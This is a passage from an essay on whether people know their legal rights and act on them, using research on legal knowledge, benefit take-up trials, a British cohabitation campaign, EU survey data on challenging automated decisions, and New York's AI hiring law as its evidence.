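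The same Victorians were much better at recognising other people's legal problems. When interviewers described eight everyday situations, respondents said the law was relevant much more often than not. In an earlier Australian survey, the average respondent thought the law was relevant to 44 of 60 such situations. One likely reason is that a description includes the facts that matter, such as who owes what to whom, whereas someone like Nadia has only a short email telling her that she can't have a loan.

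People are much more likely to use a lawyer when they see their problem as legal. In England and Wales, 19% used a lawyer and 44% handled the problem alone when they called it legal, compared with 7% and 59% when they did not. In Victoria, people got legal advice for 35% of the problems they saw as legal and 14% of the others.

These findings are associations, so they don't show that more people would get legal help if more recognised their problems as legal. Some people may call a problem legal because they have already seen a solicitor about it by the time an interviewer asks. People also think of divorce as legal partly because it usually involves lawyers. The English and Welsh figures come from a statistical model, which can adjust only for what the interviewers recorded.

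A serious problem may also make people both think of the law and call a lawyer. Balmer and colleagues tested part of this with 1,803 Americans. Each participant read three invented disputes, with the tax authorities, an employer, and a relative handling a dead person's estate. The researchers varied at random who had made the mistake, who owed money to whom, and how much was at stake, from $500 to $50,000. Participants saw 78.4% of the disputes as legal matters. When more money was at stake, they were more likely to call a dispute legal and to say they would get a lawyer. So the stakes could explain at least some of the link in ordinary surveys between seeing a problem as legal and getting a lawyer.

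The researchers didn't vary whether participants thought of a dispute as legal, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it that way is enough to send people to lawyers. People's answers about invented disputes are also a poor guide to what they do. Participants said they would get a lawyer's help in 55.7% of cases, but Pleasence and Balmer's *How People Resolve ‘Legal’ Problems* found that people in England and Wales sought advice from a law firm for only 9.4% of their most severe problems. The *Report of the Pilot Victorian Legal Understanding and Lawyer Use (V-LULU) Survey* (2025), from VLSB+C, the regulator of Victoria's lawyers, found that the most serious issues were among those for which people least often sought any help.

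Unlike the use of lawyers, the use of advice agencies did not vary with whether people saw their problem as legal. In England and Wales, 5% used them either way. Nadia would be unwise to spend much on a solicitor over a €6,000 loan, but she could write to the bank herself or ask a consumer association for help. She may not need to think of the refusal as legal to do either, and it might be enough to know that a person can look at it again.

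### Mistakes that follow custom and fairness

Many people make the same mistakes about their legal rights, whereas a lack of knowledge alone would produce scattered errors. Pleasence, Balmer and Denvir studied this in *Wrong about rights* (2017), using interviews in England and Wales in which people heard three invented stories and then answered factual questions. According to one of the researchers' account for Ulster University, people got 71% right on rented housing, 66% on employment and 34% on consumer law. The consumer law score is well below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

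To score that badly on yes/no questions, people must believe false things about the law. The researchers think people picked these beliefs up in shops. Many shops refund a customer who bought something by mistake or replace a faulty product with a new one, even where the law doesn't require it, and customers who are used to this assume it does. People who'd had a consumer problem and said they mostly or completely knew their rights did no better than the rest.

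People's beliefs about family law follow their ideas of fairness. In a British survey in 2004, many people wrongly thought that unmarried partners gain rights over time, and that unmarried fathers have the same rights and responsibilities as married ones. Pleasence and Balmer later described an invented couple to people, randomly varying whether the couple were married and how long they had been together, from one month to 20 years. People were wrong about the law on both marriage and cohabitation, and their errors were in the direction of what the public thinks the law should be.

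Such beliefs can survive much contrary evidence. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California, who were sure that if a car hits a cow on open range, "the motorist buys the cow". They went on believing this even though insurers and courts had repeatedly followed other principles. Teaching doesn't always help much either. Students who had finished a course in family law knew more about divorce than students about to start it, but the researchers who tested them still found their ideas "highly inaccurate".

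### A right with no custom behind it

None of the questions in these tests concerned AI decisions, so applying the results to Nadia is an inference. Pollsters have asked people whether they have heard of their data protection rights, but someone can have heard of a right without knowing when it applies. Most people have returned something to a shop, but probably very few have asked a bank for a human review of their credit score, so most people don't know from experience what happens when somebody asks.

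People who don't know their rights will probably guess from what seems fair or from how lenders usually behave. Nadia might assume that a bank must give reasons for refusing her because that seems fair. She would be roughly right, but by luck, and she'd have little to say if the bank told her otherwise. Or she might conclude from how lenders behave that banks don't have to explain anything, which is what the Finnish lender in the building-materials case told its customer when he first asked.

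The second mistake would do more harm. Shoppers who confuse custom with law mostly lose nothing, because shops are more generous than they have to be. But if lenders and employers habitually tell people less than the law requires, people who assume this is all the law requires won't know to ask for more. If beliefs about AI decisions become as fixed as the ranchers' did, it may be easier to teach people about these rights now than in ten years, although the rules are still changing.

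Researchers could check this fairly cheaply by adapting the cohabitation experiment. They could describe a woman who was refused a loan, randomly vary whether a loan officer or a scoring system made the decision, and ask respondents what the bank owes her.

### Who knows less

Legal knowledge varies most consistently with age. Middle-aged people tend to do best on knowledge tests, and in Victoria the youngest adults did worst. In England and Wales, young people did badly on renting but fairly well on work and shopping, while the oldest scored low on every topic. Victorians who mainly spoke another language at home, or who were in financial distress, also tended to know less, though most of the differences between groups in Victoria were modest. Wintersteiger reports that migrants and lower-skilled workers in England and Wales also tended to know less.

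Education makes less difference to people's knowledge of their rights than their own reports suggest. In several surveys, people without qualifications were more likely to say that they didn't know their rights. But when researchers tested knowledge in England and Wales, people without qualifications scored higher on rented housing, and there was little sign of a difference on work or shopping. People with less education may just be more willing to admit that they don't know. Men may similarly be less willing than women to admit it. In an older study, men were more likely than women to think that they knew the law, but women in Victoria scored slightly higher than men.

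People also don't reliably know the law that affects them most. The Legal Education Foundation reports that, in a study of about 4,000 people, employees knew more about employment law than other people did, but renters understood the law on renting no better than anyone else. So we can't assume that people who often apply for credit will learn their rights by doing so.

Survey estimates of how many people know their rights vary, largely because the question is worded differently. In one English and Welsh survey, 64.8% of people said they did not know their rights, according to Advicenow's *Knowledge, capability and experience of rights problems*. Interviewers in 2010 offered a scale instead, and people said they had known their rights completely or mostly at the start of 41% of their problems, and partly for another 20%. The share of problems in which people said they knew their rights is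 therefore 61% if "partly" counts as knowing and 41% if it does not.

### What short tests miss

People can answer a yes/no question about the law correctly because they know the law, because they guess, or because their sense of fairness happens to agree with it. Such a test also doesn't measure whether they could explain their right to someone who disputes it. Denvir, Balmer and Pleasence (2013), in *When legal rights are not a reality*, examined this using the 2010 survey. Interviewers asked people who said they completely or mostly knew their legal position to describe it briefly.

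They did so for 1,056 problems. In 42% of cases they described a right or a legal position, and in 25.9% they only recounted what had happened. In another 11.1% they said they didn't know or couldn't put it into words, although they had just claimed to know. In the rest, they mostly gave opinions or mentioned something vague like "human rights". How well people answered was not significantly linked to their education.

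This method has its own weaknesses. The researchers did not check whether the answers were right, so the 42% may include people who were mistaken. Some of those who only told their story may have known their rights but misunderstood the question. People's views of their own knowledge also changed over time. When interviewers asked about the same problem in the second round of the survey, 24.6% claimed less knowledge than they had the first time.

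Nadia needs more than legal knowledge. In Victoria, 58.7% of people said they at least sometimes had trouble finding the right person to speak to in an organisation. Of those interviewed, 63% were confident of a fair result in a dispute with substantial disagreement, but only 26% were confident if it went to court and they had to face a barrister alone.

One person who told Denvir and colleagues' interviewers that they knew their legal position had a problem much like Nadia's. When asked to describe that position, the person said that an agency had given them a poor score, that they had done nothing wrong, and that "they would not let me see my score in details".

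## Does learning about a right lead people to use it?

Someone could read a leaflet about their right to a human review of a bank's AI decision, understand it, and still never write to the bank. Public legal education helps only if knowing about a right changes what people do, or at least how well they do it. Researchers have studied this with surveys, which compare people who know their rights with people who don't, and with experiments, in which they tell only some people about a right.

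### People who know their rights do better alone

Denvir, Balmer and Buck (2012), in *Informed Citizens?*, analysed a 2006–2009 survey of 10,537 adults in England and Wales, in which about 65% of people hadn't known their rights when their problem arose. Knowing their rights was not associated with any particular way of dealing with a problem. People who knew their rights also did not rely less on advisers, although earlier research had suggested they would. According to Advicenow, the British legal information site that summarised the data, people who didn't know their rights got advice less often, and more often tried to get it and failed.

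Knowledge mattered more for how problems ended. Among people who handled a problem alone, 65% of those who knew their rights met their objectives in full, compared with 30% of those who didn't know them. Among people who got advice, knowing their rights made little difference, perhaps because their advisers knew the law. Denvir and her co-authors therefore suggested that a lack of legal knowledge could help show who most needs free advice.

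Nadia would probably write to the bank alone, so a gap of 35 percentage points looks like a strong reason to teach her the law. Some interviewees also thought that knowing the law would have helped them. One said, "I should have found out about my legal position before ending the contract".

But the gap may have other causes. Confident, organised people may be more likely to learn their rights and better at arguing with a landlord. People who won a dispute may also be more likely than those who lost to tell an interviewer afterwards that they had known their rights. People's reports of their own knowledge are also unreliable, and Denvir and colleagues later found that some people overestimated their rights and others underestimated them.

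The type of problem could also produce such a gap. People with problems such as clinical negligence had poor knowledge of their rights, and these problems would be hard to resolve alone even for someone who knew the law. Suppose that knowledge has no effect, and that 75% of people fully solve an easy problem alone but only 20% solve a hard one. If 80% of the people who know their rights have easy problems, compared with 20% of those who don't, then 64% of the people who know their rights will succeed, and 31% of the others. I invented the percentages in this example, and real problems are probably not divided so unevenly, but the results are close to the survey's 65% and 30%.

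An experiment avoids these difficulties because the researchers decide at random who gets the information. Before looking at the experiments, it helps to know what could stop someone from acting on the information.

### Why people leave a known right unused

*The Importance of Doing Nothing* (Sandefur, 2007) describes five reasons for doing nothing about problems with money or housing, drawn from focus groups. The reasons were shame, a feeling of having too little power, fear, gratitude, and the "frustrated resignation" that people may fall into after repeatedly failing to solve their problems. Fear, gratitude and resignation all reflected lessons from earlier problems. Focus groups can't show how common each reason is, but in the United States the poorest households are the least likely to do anything about such problems.

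Legal education is harder when people are resigned. Someone whose last three complaints came to nothing has reason to expect the next one to fail, and telling her that she has a right to complain doesn't change that. If her expectation is accurate, she is sensible to do nothing, and the organisation needs to handle complaints better. If she has just been unlucky, or is judging a bank's review desk by her experience with a landlord, it might help to tell her how often people like her succeed, but few organisations publish that figure.

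People have most reason to be afraid to complain or ask questions when the other side still has some power over them. A tenant may expect a rent increase if she complains about the damp, and an employee who asks how an algorithm ranked her may worry about her next promotion. Nadia has less to lose because the bank has already turned her down, although she might wonder whether a complaint will count against her next application.

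Bad experiences in one part of the legal system can also discourage people from using another. In *Race, Class, and Access to Civil Justice*, Greene connects poor Americans' bad experiences with the criminal justice system to their decisions not to seek help with civil problems. People who have learned to stay away from officials may not see a credit dispute as separate from their dealings with the police.

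Confidence matters too. Pleasence and Balmer describe a survey in England and Wales that asked people to imagine various legal problems and say how likely they were to reach a solution. The more confident people were, the less often they did nothing about real problems. People who had had a real problem tended to be less confident, and those who had had more problems tended to be less confident still. The exception was people who felt they had known their rights, who were more confident. Education might therefore protect people's confidence, but it is equally possible that confident people are more willing to say they knew their rights.

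The cost of legal help seems to deter people less than one might expect. In a later survey of 668 adults by Sandefur, people rarely mentioned cost as a reason for not getting help, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. She concluded that how people think about their problems makes them less likely to turn to lawyers, and often to anyone outside their own circle.

Some people don't object because they think the decision is fair. In *Paying Your Fair Share*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner ran a field experiment with American homeowners, who can appeal against their property tax. Homeowners who came to believe that other households paid a higher average rate were less likely to appeal. By analogy, a borrower who hears that the bank scores everybody the same way may see less reason to complain, even if the bank has her income wrong.

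### Letters about unclaimed money

The best experiments on telling people about an entitlement involve welfare benefits and tax credits. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food assistance (SNAP, formerly food stamps) but didn't receive it. Older recipients got about $1,500 a year on average.

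The researchers randomly divided these people into three equal groups. The first got nothing new. The second got a letter from the state's human services department, followed by a reminder postcard, saying they probably qualified and giving a number to call. The third got almost the same letter and postcard, but the number was for a charity whose staff filled in the application with them, helped them collect documents and dealt with the department's questions.

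| | Enrolled after nine months | Cost per additional person enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 6% | – |
| Letter | 11% | About $20 |
| Letter and help with applying | 18% | About $60 |

The letter alone nearly doubled enrolment, adding 5 percentage points, so lack of information was an obstacle. Help added another 7 points. In both groups that got a letter, about 30% of people phoned, which suggests the difference between them came from what happened after the call. Attention also mattered, because leaving out the reminder postcard cut the letter's effect by about a fifth.

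About 75% of applications succeeded in all three groups, so the letters didn't attract hopeless cases, which is one worry about publicising a right. But the people who responded to the letters had higher incomes, were less ill, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language than those who enrolled without a letter. The 70% who never phoned looked needier than those who did. Felstiner and colleagues feared that cheaper courts and free lawyers would widen gaps in the same way.

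The wording of a letter can matter as much as sending one. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax authority on the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to working people on low incomes. They wrote to all 35,050 Californian taxpayers who appeared eligible for the 2009 credit but had not claimed it, even after one reminder. To claim, people only had to sign a one-page worksheet and post it in a stamped envelope.

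Of those who got the standard mailing, 14% claimed. A simpler notice or a shorter worksheet raised this to 23%, and a simple notice with the range of possible payments in its headline raised it to 31%. Telling people how little time the form took made no difference, and neither did attempts to reduce the stigma of claiming. So a clear letter more than doubled the response, which matters for anyone who drafts notices about AI decisions. Still, more than two thirds of the people who got the best version left the money unclaimed, although a typical recipient was owed over $500 and had an income of about $14,000. (They had already passed up two chances to claim, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.)

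In a larger set of trials of the same tax credit, none of the messages had a detectable effect on whether households filed a tax return or claimed the credit. *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments with a million observations, which varied the messages' content, design, sender and means of delivery. With samples of that size, chance is unlikely to explain the lack of a detectable effect.

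The most likely reason for the difference is how much people still had to do. Bhargava and Manoli wrote to people who had already filed a tax return and only needed to sign a form. Linos and colleagues concluded that light-touch messages can't overcome the obstacles facing low-income households that don't file returns. These households still had a lot of paperwork to do after getting the message. A leaflet about rights over AI decisions would probably work better if the bank's refusal email had a button for requesting a review than if Nadia had to find out which department to write to.

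### Claiming a benefit and challenging a decision

Claiming a benefit is easier than challenging a decision. The tax authority wrote to people because it believed it owed them money, and it wanted them to claim. Nadia's bank has already decided against her and gains little from encouraging her to object. She doesn't know whether it made a mistake, so she can't tell whether objecting is worth an evening's work. She may need evidence that the bank holds, and she has to tell the bank it was wrong, which many people dislike doing.

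In one respect she is better placed than the people in these trials, because she wanted the loan enough to apply for it and the refusal has just reminded her that she doesn't have it. A pensioner who has lived without food assistance for years may feel less urgency. So we can't assume that the letters would have the same effect for AI decisions. The effect could be larger or smaller, though the obstacles seem more likely to make it smaller.

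Property tax appeals are a closer match. An American county estimates what a house is worth, and the owner can argue that the estimate is too high. *My Taxes Are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) combined a field experiment with a natural comparison to find out why households appeal. Both the money they expected to save and the trouble of filing had a significant effect. An earlier version of the paper also discussed how cheap measures aimed at disadvantaged groups could reduce economic and racial gaps in who appeals. A borrower who has no idea whether the bank made a mistake can't easily judge what she might gain from a review, so telling her only that she has a right to one leaves out much of what she would want to know.

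People are also less likely to appeal if they expect to be treated unfairly. Minority homeowners in the United States pay a disproportionate share of property tax but appeal less often. In a survey experiment with homeowners in Indiana, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, found that perceived discrimination and gaps in information both contributed to the lower appeal rate. Better information could therefore narrow the gap without closing it. The same may well apply to credit scores, where people who suspect discrimination have more reason than others to challenge a decision but may be less confident that a challenge will work.

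Eviction cases are even closer to a dispute, since the tenant faces an opponent in court. In New Orleans, volunteers used the contact details on eviction filings to reach tenants by phone, post and home visit. They explained how hearings work and how to apply for help with rent. According to the US housing organisation NLIHC, the tenants they contacted were 13% less likely to receive an eviction judgment, and phone calls and visits worked best.

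This is one of the few findings that link legal information to how a case ended, but it is weaker evidence than the benefit trials. Tenants whom volunteers reached may differ from those with a dead phone number. They may be more likely to still live in the flat, for instance. The information also told tenants how to get money for rent, and money can stop an eviction whether or not the tenant understands the procedure. The study took place during a federal moratorium on evictions, when tenants had more to gain than usual from knowing the rules.

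*Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court*, a University of Pennsylvania trial in Philadelphia scheduled to run from January 2025 to March 2026, randomly assigns tenants awaiting a hearing to three groups, one of which gets no information. It addresses the question more exactly by separating tenants who don't know they have a court date from those who know but don't believe that attending will help. Similarly, a better notice would help Nadia if she doesn't know about the review, but not if she knows about it and expects the bank to repeat its decision.

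### What trials of legal education measure

Public legal education, such as a course or a website, can change what people know, how confident they feel, what they do, and how their problems turn out. Most evaluations cover only knowledge and confidence, which are the easiest to measure.

In the largest randomised trial among them, Casalis, Hangartner and colleagues (2024) studied 1,707 refugees and asylum seekers in Greece, nearly half of whom did not know how to seek help after violence. The researchers offered some of them legal information, either on a website or in a WhatsApp chat with a caseworker, and compared them with a control group. Participants could ignore the offer, so the trial also showed which kind of information people wanted.

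Three months later, knowledge of what Greek law counts as exploitation had risen by 0.23 to 0.7 standard deviations, and confidence in responding to violence by 0.26 to 0.57. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.23 moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, and a rise of 0.7 to about the 76th. These are respectable effects for such a cheap measure, but the effects on other outcomes were limited.

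More people used the website than the chat, but the chat helped its users more. A ministry choosing between a web page on AI decisions and a staffed helpline would face the same trade-off. The chat is closer to individual assistance than to education, like the charity's phone line in Pennsylvania or the work of community paralegals, who are non-lawyers trained to help people with their cases.

Classes can also improve knowledge. *Does Community Legal Education work?* (Hose, Ferrari and Baglin, 2018) reports that adult migrants and refugees in English classes in Victoria understood the law on buying a car significantly better after a lesson on consumer contracts. The paper's own study, of lessons on public transport fines for pupils with a mild intellectual disability, was designed more carefully. It compared pupils who had the lessons with pupils at other schools who hadn't yet had them.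 Interviewers spoke to everyone three times, the last time four months after the earlier interviews, and asked open questions because multiple choice would have invited guessing. The people who scored the answers didn't know which school a pupil attended. The study measured understanding and confidence, but not whether pupils went on to dispute unfair fines.

Newer work has the same limit. *Can a legal literacy campaign build citizen trust?* (Kasim, Cyan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 196 people who had court cases in the tribal areas of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, in Pakistan. Participants received messages about procedures, appeals and other ways to seek justice, which is the kind of information Nadia would need. The trial tested whether people came to see the courts as fairer and more efficient. That is a reasonable question after a court reform, but people can come to trust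 a court without using it.

An evaluation of Legal Choices, a British website about legal services, recruited only 40 people and aimed instead to find out what users thought of the site. Participants found it useful as an overview at the start of a problem but less useful for the specific steps they could take, according to Legal Futures' *Using Legal Choices “improves understanding”*. The site had 3.6 million visitors in three years, yet most participants had never heard of it, which made them trust it less. A new website on AI rights would start with the same disadvantage, unlike a consumer association that people already know.

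There is fair evidence that legal education raises knowledge, some evidence that it raises confidence, and much less evidence that it gets people to act. Nobody seems to have taught people about rights over AI decisions in a controlled trial and counted the requests that followed.

### The Living Together campaign

One British campaign shows the gap that can exist between knowing the law and acting on it. A survey in 2000 found that most people believed in "common law marriage", the mistaken idea that unmarried partners gain the rights of married couples over time. In England and Wales, an unmarried woman whose partner dies without a will may have no automatic claim to the house. In 2004 the government began funding the Living Together campaign, whose website explained the law and offered documents to download.

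Nationally, the share of the public who believed the myth fell slightly, from 56% in 2001 to 51% in 2006, and the share of cohabitants fell from 59% to 53%, according to research led by the legal scholar Anne Barlow at the University of Exeter. She found that the campaign had made people more uncertain rather than better informed. The surveys before and after the campaign had no comparison group, so something else may explain even this small fall. There was also no lasting decline. The University of Exeter's *46% of us are under the wrong impression* reports that 47% of people in England and Wales believed the myth in 2005 and 46% in 2019.

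People who used the website learned much more. Barlow, Burgoyne and Smithson (2007), in *The Living Together Campaign*, surveyed 102 visitors and interviewed 30 of these visitors and their partners. Of those surveyed, 90% said the site had improved their knowledge of their legal position. Another finding was that 35% intended to act on it, such as by making a will, but few if any had done so by the end of the project.

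These people had looked for legal information, two thirds of them by searching the web, so they were probably more motivated than the average cohabitant. The project lasted less than a year, and some may have acted later. But *Cohabitation and the law* (Burgoyne, Clery and colleagues, 2008) reports that even before the campaign, very few cohabitants who understood their position had taken suitable steps to protect themselves, though many had meant to.

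The visitors gave ordinary reasons for the delay. More than a third said they intended to act but hadn't got around to it. One in ten said their partner wouldn't agree, and the same proportion said they needed legal advice but couldn't afford it. Others thought raising the subject might damage the relationship. In the interviews, people also complained that there was nothing suitable to do, because the agreement suggested on the website might not be legally binding, a problem better teaching wouldn't have fixed.

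Nadia should be more likely to act because she needs nobody's agreement, isn't planning for a death or a separation that may never come, and has a reason to act today, since she has just been refused. Barlow and colleagues thought campaigns would work better if they reached couples at turning points, such as buying a home together or having a child. Researchers call this "just in time" education, as opposed to "just in case" education, which comes before any problem. For AI decisions, the right time is the day of the refusal, and the bank is the organisation that knows when that is.

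The campaign also gave the government an argument against reform. When the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Lester proposed a bill to give cohabitants more rights, the Attorney General cited Barlow's findings of better public awareness to explain why the government opposed it. A government under pressure to strengthen rights over AI decisions could likewise run a campaign about existing rights instead of improving them.

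### A thousand wrong refusals

An invented example combines these findings. Suppose banks wrongly refuse 1,000 people. Half of them learn that AI was used, 40% of those know they have a right to challenge the decision, half of those see that something may be wrong and decide to act, and 40% of those who act finish the process. Now suppose a perfect campaign teaches everyone about the right, and nothing else changes. The table shows how many people remain at each step, and how many would remain if only 5% learned that AI was used.

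| | Half learn of AI, 40% know the right | Half learn of AI, everyone knows | 5% learn of AI, 40% know the right | 5% learn of AI, everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Learn that AI was used | 500 | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Know the right | 200 | 500 | 20 | 50 |
| Decide to act | 100 | 250 | 10 | 25 |
| Finish | 40 | 100 | 4 | 10 |

Teaching people about the right helps few of them if most never learn that AI was used. The campaign adds 60 completed challenges if half the people learn about the AI, but only six if 5% do. Even with perfect knowledge and the better notices, 900 of the 1,000 people never complete a challenge, and the bank will uphold its mistaken decision for some of the 100 who do.

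These figures assume that people who learn about the right from the campaign act on it as often as those who already knew about it, which may well be wrong. Those who already knew may have looked it up because they were inclined to object, and the people a campaign informs may include many who are resigned or afraid. If the newly informed decide to act only half as often as the others, 25% of the time, the campaign raises the total from 40 to 70 rather than to 100. If they also finish only half as often, the total rises to 55.

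The assumption could also fail in the other direction. Someone who is told about the right and given a form on the day she is refused might be more likely to use it than someone who half remembers it from school. Results from the simplified tax-credit notices suggest that timing and a short form can help, at least when almost no other steps remain.

No campaign reaches everyone, either. In Pennsylvania, about 30% of people phoned after receiving a personally addressed letter about money they could probably get. If a campaign on AI decisions taught the right to 30% of those who didn't know it, the share who know would rise from 40% to 58%. In the version where half of the people learn about the AI, and with the original assumption about acting, 58 people would then finish a challenge instead of 40. Help with the process would lead to more completed challenges in this example. If advisers doubled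 the share of people who finish from 40% to 80%, 80 of the 100 people who had decided to act would complete a challenge, without anyone learning a new right. But advisers cost more than leaflets, and they would have to find those 100 people.

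## How often do people challenge automated decisions?

In a large survey in 2019, 8% of Europeans said they had used their right to have a say in an automated decision, which would amount to tens of millions of people. In New York, the city agency that enforces a law on AI in hiring received two complaints about it in two years. Much of the difference arises because the survey counts people who say they have used a right, while the New York figure counts complaints to one agency about one law.

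### What Europeans said in 2019

Eurobarometer's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019) reports on interviews with 27,524 people across the EU in March 2019, ten months after the GDPR began to apply. Interviewers asked people whether they had heard of each of six rights and whether they had used it. One was the right to have a say in automated decisions. The interviewers' example was an algorithm that decides whether someone gets a loan, which is close to Nadia's refusal.

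| Right | Had heard of it | Had used it | Users as a share of those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to direct marketing | 59% | 24% | 41% |
| Get access to one's data | 65% | 18% | 28% |
| Correct wrong data | 61% | 16% | 26% |
| Have data deleted | 57% | 13% | 23% |
| Move data to another provider | 50% | 13% | 26% |
| Have a say in automated decisions | 41% | 8% | 20% |

The right on automated decisions comes last in every column. Lack of awareness explains only part of this, because among people who had heard of each right, the share who had used it was half as large for automated decisions as for direct marketing. This may be because people get unwanted adverts every week, while most never see a scoring system at work.

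If everyone had heard of the right on automated decisions and 20% used it, its use would rise from 8% to about 20%. But people who first heard of it from a campaign would probably use it less than those who already knew about it.

The 8% is itself hard to believe. The EU had more than 400 million people aged 15 or over at the time, so it would mean that over 30 million of them had used this right. Yet the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, already restricted purely automated decisions, and legal scholars have described that rule as a dead letter. It would be odd if a right that hardly anyone used for two decades had become so popular within ten months. Some people probably had something simpler in mind, such as phoning the bank after a refusal or switching off personalised adverts. The question didn't ask what they had done, or when. (Random error is not the problem, since in a sample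 this large it is well under one percentage point.)

The 8% is a share of everyone interviewed, including people who had never faced an automated decision, so it isn't a use rate either. The survey is consistent with a use rate of 10%, if 80% of those interviewed had faced such a decision, or 50%, if only 16% had.

These figures are more than seven years old and date from before most people had used an AI chatbot. They also varied widely between countries. In Sweden, 90% of people had heard of the GDPR, but in France, where Nadia lives, only 44% had, the lowest share in the EU. Across the EU, 57% had heard that their country had a data protection authority, but only 20% knew which body it was. The 57% was up 20 percentage points from 2015, so awareness can rise quickly when a new law gets a lot of publicity, although the answer options had changed slightly between the surveys.

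The European Commission's *Data Protection Regulation one year on* (2019) presented the survey results as encouraging and announced an awareness campaign to get people to read privacy statements and adjust their privacy settings. Only 13% of internet users surveyed said they read such statements in full, and two thirds of the rest said the statements were too long. The Commission also urged companies to write shorter, clearer statements. But following the campaign's advice would have taught people little about what to do after a bank's algorithm turned them down.

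### What New York requires employers to tell applicants

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers only software that scores, ranks or recommends people for a job or promotion, so researchers and auditors have been able to check in some detail how the law works. The city council passed it in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023 after two delays. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year for differences between sexes and racial groups, and the employer has published a summary of the results.

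The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city three things:

- that it will use an automated tool to assess them, at least ten business days beforehand
- which qualifications and characteristics the tool will consider, also ten business days beforehand
- what kind of data it collects for the tool, where the data comes from and how long it keeps the data, either on its website or within 30 days of a written request

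The law requires employers to notify "each such employee or candidate", but the city's rules for applying the law let an employer put the notice in the job advert or on the jobs page of its website instead of sending a personal message. An applicant who finds the job on LinkedIn and applies there may never visit that page.

The notice must also let a candidate *request* an alternative selection process, but the city's rules expressly do not require any employer to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, overstates this right by calling it a right to "opt out". An employer may have to make an accommodation under other laws, for example for a disabled applicant. Anyone else can ask for a human to read her CV, but if the employer refuses, she must either accept the automated process or withdraw her application.

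The law doesn't require an employer that rejects an applicant to explain her score, correct a mistake in her data or look at her application again. She gets a notice and can complain to the city, but she has no right under this law to contest the result.

The rules also restrict the law to cases where the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives an AI score 30% of the weight, and a CV review and an interview 35% each, the law doesn't cover the tool, even if the score decides many close cases. Another employer could use the same software but give it 40% of the weight, and the other two 30% each, and would have to comply, though applicants couldn't see the difference between the two companies.

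### The search for notices

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job applicants could find the notices and audit reports that the law requires employers to publish. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents after an hour of training. The researchers assigned them employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated applicant might, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

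Among 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice. The students described the search as frustrating and often ran out of time after clicking through more than a dozen pages. Employers put the documents in various places, including page footers and FAQs, and mixed them in with privacy notices and diversity statements. Some of what students took for notices were statements that the employer did not use such tools.

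The audit reports and notices that could be found weren't much help either. None of the reports explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned the types of data the employer collected.

About 95% of the employers had no notice that the students could find, but an outsider can't tell whether the lack of a notice is a breach of the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". An employer without a notice may be breaking the law, but it may also not use a hiring tool, or have decided that its tool has too little weight to count. It may also send its notices by email, which the students could not have received because they didn't submit applications.

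They also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Employers that don't use the tools don't have to post notices, so a low number of notices doesn't necessarily mean low compliance.

Some employers probably did withhold documents. *Null Compliance* mentions interviews in which several auditing firms said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. A published audit that shows a racial gap could help someone sue the employer, while the fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day counts as a separate violation. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an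 effective auditing regime.

### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In January 2024, half a year after enforcement began, a spokesman said the department had received no complaints, according to *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), an article from the accountants' association NYSSCPA. Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, said, "Unless there's some enforcement action, employers will probably ignore it."

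In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news article written with the help of AI.

The Comptroller's auditors tried to complain themselves by calling 311, the city's general number for information and complaints, and saying they had a problem with a hiring tool. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that three of the 12 calls reached the right department. Operators sent eight callers to the state's labour department and told one to complain to the employer. DLA Piper also reports that 75% of the calls were misdirected.

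Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city's website had no explicit instructions for complaints about hiring tools, and that the department had done very little to tell the public about the law. They work for a firm that advises employers on bias audits, so they have an interest in employers taking the law seriously. Most of the test calls didn't appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools, so a similar call from a member of the public would probably be missing from the total of two.

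The department had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible breaches, in matters such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them and the way companies published the results. One company may account for several of these breaches, and nobody has proved them in court. All 32 companies had published an audit, so they had at least tried to comply, and the check couldn't have identified companies that used a hiring tool and published nothing.

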